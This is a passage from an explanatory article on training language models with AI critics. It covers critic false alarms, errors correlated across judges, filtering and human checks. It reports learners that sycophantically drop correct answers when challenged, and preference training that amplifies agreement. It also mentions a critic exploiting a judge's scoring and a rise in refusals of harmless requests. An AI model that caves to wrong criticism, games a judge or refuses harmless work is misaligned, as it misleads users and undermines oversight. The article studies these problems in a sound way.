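| Vague advice | The critic asks the learner to check its reasoning. | The learner may repeat $60.50 or change a correct step. |
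| Shared blind spot | The critic also reads 25% as $25. | The critic approves $60.50, and so does any judge with the same habit. |

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

A critic can usually find more errors by reporting more problems, but then it also invents more. OpenAI ran into this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviewed ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To train it, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and explained each one as if they had found it in a code review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

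CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who took about 50 minutes per program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models invented problems and complained about trivia much more often than people did, and the models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest

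reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ produces longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value of λ would be best for training a model, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

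OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The other 76% of reports were false or about minor problems.

OpenAI's later code reviewer accepts more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want each comment to have a high value of

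P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Trębacz and colleagues think over-sensitivity is acceptable in automated checks used for training, but not in a reviewer whose comments people have to read. This makes sense for a reward, where a false alarm lowers a good answer's score. It applies less well to hints, because a false hint can also produce a wrong revision for the learner to imitate.

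### Missed errors and false alarms in newer models

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured both errors on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once, and three reviewers judged the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
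|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The reviewer that found the most errors wasn't the most useful, although the difference between 58% and 64% could be due to chance. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have caused some of the false alarms. 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, which lowers both of its rejection rates.

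Gemini wrongly rejected 18 of its own correct answers. It changed three of them, and all three became wrong because each problem had only one correct number. It kept the other 15. If it had changed all 18, its accuracy would have been 43%, lower than with no critic. A bad critic can therefore look harmless while the model rarely acts on its feedback, but the damage appears once training makes the model follow feedback more often.

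Coding agents that check their own work raise fewer false alarms. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents were right about 93% of the time when they reported an error, but they missed many errors. They repaired only 49% of the errors they correctly detected. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), models that noticed a wrong answer replaced it with another wrong one more than half the time in every setting with enough data.

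A model can miss an error even when the information needed to catch it is available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed agent runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A critic could look for such contradictions, for example by comparing each claim in a plan with earlier tool outputs.

### Wrong reasons and vague advice

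A critic can give a wrong explanation even when it has been shown the correct answer. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, gave a critic the right answer to each question and found that it sometimes still defended its own wrong answer. The critic was the same model as the one it criticised, so both had the same misconceptions. Requiring the critic to restate the correct answer and give a verdict before explaining reduced the problem. As with SCRIT's corrections, a trainer would have to remove the restated answer before using the critique as a hint.

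A critic can also reason correctly about the problem but misread the learner's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a Claude Opus critic checking an answer to a grid puzzle. The critic worked out the correct rule and predicted the same row of numbers that the answer contained, but then misquoted the row as containing a 7 and called that number illegal. When the answering model quoted the actual row, which had no 7, the critic repeated its objection. A simple program could catch such false alarms by checking that every passage the critic quotes appears in the answer.

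Vague advice causes a different problem, because it flags an error without showing how to correct it. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), an extra check flagged unreliable values without supplying the correct ones. For one property, formation energy, the check raised the share of errors detected from 19% to about 95% where the program could extract a value, but the answers didn't become more accurate. Only 46% of the regenerated values were correct, because the model often replaced one wrong number with another.

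Usefulness is harder to measure on tasks without answer keys. *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback on research papers and counted a comment as successful if the reviewed paper's authors would accept it and act on it. A classifier trained on real author responses, together with a quality filter, predicted success for 8.0% of Qwen3-8B's comments and 45.8% of GPT-5.2's. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B raised its rate to 14.7%. The classifier is often wrong, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the percentages. Still, most of a small model's comments on a paper are probably poor hints.

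### Blind spots that models share

A second model is a good check on the critic only if the two make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

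Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how this weakens a panel of judges that choose the better of two answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. For five open models, each used with two kinds of prompt, ρ was 0.21, so ten judges counted as about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so three judges counted as about 1.4. These three were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety-related answer pairs, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, which is slightly worse than their individual average of 71%.

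Choosing critics from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models, compared with 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. Lu and colleagues' advice to choose a checker from another model family may therefore give less protection when both are frontier models. A small critic's errors are more independent but also more frequent.

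Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the errors that a cheaper kind of judge made confidently. Some of these may not be errors, since the judges may have read the rules literally where the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

### How a wrong hint changes the learner

Suppose the learner correctly answers $66, the critic claims that the 25 means dollars, and the learner revises its answer to $60.50. Fine-tuning then makes $60.50 more likely. DPO does more damage, because it also makes $66 less likely. Self-distillation does harm even without a wrong revision, because the false hint directly lowers the probability of the correct step. In the next round, the learner may answer $60.50 on its first try. A critic that misreads the problem the same way will approve this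 answer, so the learner won't get a hint that might correct it. Tayal and colleagues describe a similar problem in agents that store feedback in memory, where one bad entry can spread mistakes to later tasks.

Accuracy can rise even when many revisions are wrong. In an invented example, the learner answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. The critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. Revision fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and breaks 30% of the flagged right ones.

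| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 600 | 400 |
| Answers the critic flags | 90 | 320 |
| Right after revision | 63 | 160 |
| Wrong after revision | 27 | 160 |

The number of correct answers rises to 600 + 160 − 27 = 733. However, 187 of the 410 revisions (46%) are wrong, and training on all of them would teach the learner many mistakes. A filter that passes 95% of right revisions and 10% of wrong ones keeps about 212 right and 19 wrong, which cuts the share of wrong revisions to about 8%. Only 152 of the 212 right revisions repair an error. The other 60 replace one right answer with another, so the learner can only pick up changes in wording or style from them.

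The invented rates are within the range of recent measurements. The repair rate is close to the 49% that the coding agents achieved, and the false-alarm rate is between the 2% and 35% that Tanveer found.

The same critic becomes less useful as the learner improves. Let a be the learner's accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that end up fixed and k the share of right answers that end up broken. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the change in accuracy as

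(1 − a) · c − a · k,

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). Here c is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and k is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, so the critic stops helping once the learner is about 90% accurate. At that point the critic flags 80 wrong answers and 135 right ones, so 63% of its flags are false alarms, compared with 22% at the start. The critic hasn't changed, but it has fewer errors left to find.

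This calculation also suggests how to set the balance that McAleese and colleagues left open. When the learner is 60% accurate, finding another 10% of the wrong answers produces 20 more repairs, which is worthwhile unless the false-alarm rate rises by more than about 11 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, the same improvement produces only 5 more repairs, and a rise of about 2 points in the false-alarm rate cancels them. A critic should therefore report fewer doubtful errors as the learner improves, unless a good filter removes the damaged answers.

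### Learners that give in to criticism

A false alarm does more harm if the learner is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with whoever is talking to it even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which challenges such as "Are you sure?" made chat models drop 10% to 80% of their correct answers. This rate depends on both how much weight a model gives to the challenge and how firmly it held its answer. A model may therefore give in less often after training just because it has become more certain, and still be as easy to sway when it is unsure.

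Lee tested both the harm and the benefit of telling a model that its answer doesn't seem right. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions. After each challenge, the model could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering again.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy at which the challenge stops helping |
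|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% |

The challenge lowered accuracy only in the last row, by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The limit on reply length made a large difference. When replies were capped at 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B fixed only 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU, and its accuracy fell slightly. A trainer who limits revisions to a few words may blame the critic for a problem that the limit caused. These repair rates would probably be lower on open questions, because on a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that abandons its wrong answer and guesses among the other three is right a third of the time.

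In Lee's *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 right answers, and a critique of its reasoning did less harm. This seems to favour detailed hints, but they can be wrong too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) suggested wrong answers to models with three kinds of justification. Performance fell by a relative 34% on average when the justification was a mistaken solution written by another model, and by 11% and 7% with the other two kinds. The mistaken solutions came from the best model that had got the exercise wrong, so they resemble the honest mistakes of a capable critic. A specific reason gives the learner something to check, but it can also make a wrong hint more persuasive.

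Training on critiques that are always right can strengthen this tendency, and so can ordinary preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if human raters favour answers that accept their premises, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and optimising for that reward then makes the language model agree more.

### Answer keys, judges and voting

An answer key gives the strongest protection. If the trainer uses it to send the critic only wrong answers, the critic can't raise false alarms on right ones. In the invented example, checking the revisions against the key too would leave exactly the 160 repairs. But checking only the final answer still lets through right answers with faulty reasoning, which is one reason OPCD's filter also checks the critique. Program tests have another weakness. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model can read an accurate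 error message and still blame the wrong cause.

An independent judge can compare the revision with the first answer when there is no answer key, as for most questions of honesty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that independent judges and renewed checks of the environment are the two kinds of control that cover most of the failures it studied. The judge's independence matters a great deal. In the invented example, if the judge shares some of the critic's misconceptions and passes 40% of the wrong revisions instead of 10%, about 75 of the 287 revisions that pass are wrong (26%). This risk is greater if the critic has learned to exploit the same judge's scoring.

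Using several critics removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share. Hossain and colleagues tried to address this by giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. They score each example by dividing the number of agreeing judges by the square root of the sum of all entries in those judges' correlation matrix. Agreement among three independent judges scores 1.73, while agreement among three judges with a pairwise correlation of 0.56 scores 1.19. The trainer keeps the examples with the highest scores. This method needs a small set of trusted answers to estimate the correlations, and it may not often be worth the effort. When Hossain and colleagues used a selection procedure to choose between voting methods on eight new factuality datasets, it picked a plain majority vote every time.

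### Letting the critic abstain

A critic that can abstain when its confidence is low will raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors. Suppose the critic in the example flags 60% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. If the learner starts with 600 right answers, revision raises the total to about 715, compared with 733 with the original critic. If the learner starts with 900, revision raises the total to about 922, while the original critic would leave it almost unchanged. Abstaining is therefore most useful late in training. It depends on the critic having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, which was not true of the critic that repeatedly called for a 7 in the grid puzzle.

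### Teaching the learner to reject bad hints

The learner can also practise deciding which criticism to accept. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, have the learner answer a science question and then receive a message that opposes the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check. The trainer picks the tone at random, so the learner can't use it to tell whether the answer was right. The reward depends on both answers:

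- 1 for correcting a wrong answer;
- 0.6 for keeping a right answer;
- −0.1 for staying wrong;
- −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

A reward based only on the final answer can't separate useful corrections from harmful ones. If training leads to ten more corrections and ten more abandoned right answers, the final accuracy stays the same. The ReCrit reward also makes the learner more cautious about changing its answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a 50% chance of becoming right if the learner changes it. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, changing the answer raises the expected reward if the first answer has less than a 33% chance of being right. With the ReCrit reward, that chance has to be below about 26%.

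After this training, average accuracy following feedback rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.40% to 55.59% for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of the increase may come from better first answers and from an extra model that chose the final option. A larger limitation is that the messages contained no specific arguments, so the learner practised resisting a disapproving tone but not a detailed, false explanation, which is more harmful. A trainer with an answer key could collect cases where the critic objected to a correct answer and reward the learner for rejecting those objections.

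Too much of this training makes a model reject correct suggestions too. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a simulated user tentatively suggesting the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, while those trained with the paper's own reinforcement-learning method accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. Changing a model's internal activations directly has the same drawback. Lee found a setting that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers when it had to answer without reasoning, but the setting also cut the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

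### Using people to check the critic

People can catch mistakes that several models share, but they can read only a small part of the data. *ACT as Human* (2025) had a critic choose which image labels people should check and compared this with choosing the same number at random. The best critic cut the number of correct labels that people checked unnecessarily from 4,866 to 2,692 on one dataset, but only from 704 to 514 on another.

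Checking only the answers the critic flags can't reveal the errors it missed. In the hypothetical example, the critic leaves 590 answers unflagged, and 80 of them are wrong. A random sample of 100 unflagged answers would contain about 14 wrong ones, enough to show a problem. Human reviewers can also trust the critic too much. McAleese and colleagues warn that bugs the critic makes up could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as proof that code is safe.

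### Signs of trouble during training

A trainer can detect most of these problems by testing the learner on a few hundred questions that have trusted answers and are kept out of training. The most direct sign is a rise in the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. The trainer can use this share and the share of wrong answers that revision fixes to calculate how accurate the learner can get before the critic stops helping, then compare that limit with the learner's current accuracy in each round.

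The trainer should also count how often the critic flags correct answers as wrong, including when the learner keeps its answer, as Gemini mostly did in Tanveer's study. In safety training, more refusals of harmless requests can be a sign that the learner is changing its answers in response to these false alarms.

Another bad sign is that accuracy improves with hints while the accuracy of first answers stays the same. A drop in the number of critiques may mean that the learner is making fewer mistakes, or that it has learned the critic's errors. In the second case, accuracy on the trusted questions stalls or falls.
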